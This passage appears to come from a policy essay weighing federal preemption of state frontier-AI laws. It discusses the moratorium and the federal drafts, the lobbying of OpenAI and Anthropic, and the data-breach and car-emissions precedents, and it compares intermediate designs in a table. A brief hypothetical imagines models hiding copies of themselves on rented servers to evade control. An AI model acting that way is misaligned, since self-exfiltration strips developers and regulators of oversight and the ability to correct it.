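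If Congress displaced state law first and promised federal rules later, its past inaction would be good reason to doubt the promise, though it doesn't prove that the next Congress will fail to act. State laws also seem to have helped federal drafters. CSIS points out that the June draft of the Great American AI Act used the same main duties that the states had already adopted.

The same history supports the claim that a weak federal ceiling would be worse than none. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected in a statement quoted by Roll Call that the June draft would turn the floor set by state laws into "a federal ceiling". The moratorium clearly fits the claim because it included no federal rules to replace the state laws. The June draft fits less clearly. It would have given developers 15 days to report incidents, compared with 72 hours in New York, but it would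 also have required outside verification twice a year, which no state does.

A ceiling can also become too weak over time. If Congress passed a strict statute in 2027 and a new danger appeared in 2029, states would have to wait for Congress to amend the statute.

### States as laboratories

The second argument for state law is that states can try different rules and correct their mistakes. States have clearly revised rules before they took effect. Colorado replaced its 2024 law before it took effect, and Levy's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) describes legislators returning with narrower bills after governors vetoed or derailed broad ones. California legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before passage. Illinois later enacted an audit requirement.

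But in these cases legislators were responding to governors and industry, and had no results to learn from. A state experiment on frontier developers is also hard to evaluate. From 2028 Illinois will require audits and California won't, yet both states regulate the same companies and the same models. If Illinois's auditors make a developer safer, Californians benefit too, so comparing the two states won't show what the audits achieved. Researchers could only compare developers before and after the audits begin, and the models are changing quickly enough to make that comparison difficult.

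CSIS suggests that SB 53 may have had a "lock-in effect", in which other states moved toward California's version once it had passed. This convergence weakens the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, but it also means that states have mostly stopped experimenting with rules for frontier AI, having settled on a template before anyone knew whether it worked.

### Many enforcers

Defenders of state law argue that several enforcers are harder to capture than one federal regulator, because a company that wins over a sole regulator has won everywhere. The enforcement record supports them. Ten states are suing OpenAI, and California's Attorney General is investigating it over the Hugging Face break-in. A White House friendly to the company could pressure CAISI, but it couldn't end any of those state cases.

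State legislatures are easier to influence than this suggests. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed amendments to SB 53 that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The amendments may have been ordinary compromise, but the same few companies lobby in every state that considers a frontier bill. Dividing authority among many states seems to protect enforcement from industry influence more than it protects the drafting of laws.

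Enforcement by state attorneys general also has drawbacks. Ten of them can demand overlapping documents about the same conduct, and one who is running for governor may sue to get publicity.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic approach the states

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government for relief from "overly burdensome state laws" (Fortune, 2025). When Congress didn't provide it, the company turned to what Lehane calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* describes this as lobbying for safety laws that the industry can accept. OpenAI pressed New York's governor to match California's law, and on September 9, 2026, it endorsed four California bills, including ones on AI auditors and biological threats, according to Forkast (2026).

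Anthropic has backed progressively stricter laws, a pattern that Terms.Law (2026), a legal news site, calls a "ratchet". The company endorsed SB 53, then supported the New York and Illinois laws, and later asked Massachusetts to require independent evaluators of catastrophic risk.

The two strategies differ less in practice than in theory. Strict matching would have required OpenAI to oppose Illinois's audit, but the company endorsed it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a safety group that sponsored SB 53, told Politico he was pleasantly surprised. Anthropic circulated the October draft bill, which would have displaced the state laws that its ratchet strategy had helped create. That is consistent with the strategy only if the federal rules are stricter than the state ones, and most of the rules in the draft were not stricter.

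David Sacks, the White House adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" in October 2025, well before the company's November plan. He said it was using fear to win regulation that would suit it and was responsible for a frenzy of state laws that hurt startups. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue.

The reply is mostly right, because developers below that line escape most of the duties and the main fines. Engine makes a better version of the complaint, arguing that rules for the largest models also affect the startups that build on them. For example, a developer could pass on its costs or withdraw a model. Engine doesn't show that either has happened. The evidence supports a milder claim than Sacks's: the state laws that passed cost the leading companies little, because they mostly require what those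 companies were already doing.

### Two precedents

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that experience with other digital technologies has shown a patchwork of laws to be "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Data breach law, the longest-running example of such a patchwork, supports only part of this claim.

In 2003 California became the first state to require companies to tell people when someone had stolen their data. Two years later the data broker ChoicePoint, which had sold personal records to criminals, at first notified only about 35,000 Californians. It told roughly 110,000 people elsewhere after other states objected. By 2018 every state had a breach notification law. Congress has debated a national one since 2005 but has not passed one.

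State breach notification laws are a burden for companies, whose lawyers must check dozens of definitions and deadlines after a breach. But Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated in 2011 that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%. The researchers could measure this because states had adopted their laws at different times and the victims lived in different states. Frontier AI laws won't allow as clear a comparison.

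Congress took a different approach to car emissions. In 1967 it barred states from setting their own standards for new cars but let California apply for a waiver, because its smog was so bad and it had started regulating first. Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules. New cars now emit about 99% less of the common pollutants than 1970 models did, though federal standards also contributed to the reduction.

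The arrangement is vulnerable because it depends on federal permission. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions canceling three of California's waivers, and the state sued. An AI statute with a similar waiver system would need to make waivers hard for a hostile administration to revoke.

### Intermediate designs

Congress has options between permanently barring stricter state rules and letting every state write its own. Suppose it passes a law on frontier AI in 2027, and in 2029 researchers discover models hiding copies of themselves on rented servers. The federal rules don't mention this, and California wants to require developers to search for such copies every week.

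| Design | What California could do in 2029 | What the design gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Federal minimum | Require the searches | Uniform rules |
| Preemption that expires after three years | Wait until 2030 | State protection during the wait, and certainty afterward |
| State attorneys general enforce federal rules | Sue only if an existing federal rule applies | States' power to write new rules |
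| One alternative standard, as for cars | Require the searches if Washington grants a waiver | Other states' own ideas, and independence from Washington |
| State law yields to an equivalent federal rule | Require the searches until a federal rule matches them | A clear line, since somebody must decide what is equivalent |

A federal minimum costs developers the most if states add different rules on top of it. So far states have copied California, but that could change if California's rules become much stricter than those of other states.

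The June draft's three-year limit on preemption would have forced Congress to revisit the subject. But according to Roll Call, the draft would also have ended the authority of CAISI, the federal testing body, after three years. If Congress then failed to act, states would regain their powers at the same time as CAISI lost its authority. A better draft would let the preemption expire but keep the federal duties in force.

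Letting state attorneys general enforce the federal rules keeps a single set of rules and adds enforcers whom the President can't dismiss. Congress did this for children's online privacy in 1998. The June draft would have let attorneys general enforce its frontier standards, while the FRONTIER Act lets them enforce only the rules on independent verification organizations. If courts in different states interpreted the federal rules differently, the rules would become less uniform over time. State enforcement also wouldn't fill gaps in the rules.

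The last design is already partly law. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois each let developers meet certain state duties by complying with a substantially equivalent federal standard. Congress could use these provisions without preempting any state law, starting with incident reports. If it created one federal form, due within 72 hours, that covered everything the three states require, a developer could file it once and send copies to each state, and the states would lose only the ability to require their own forms.
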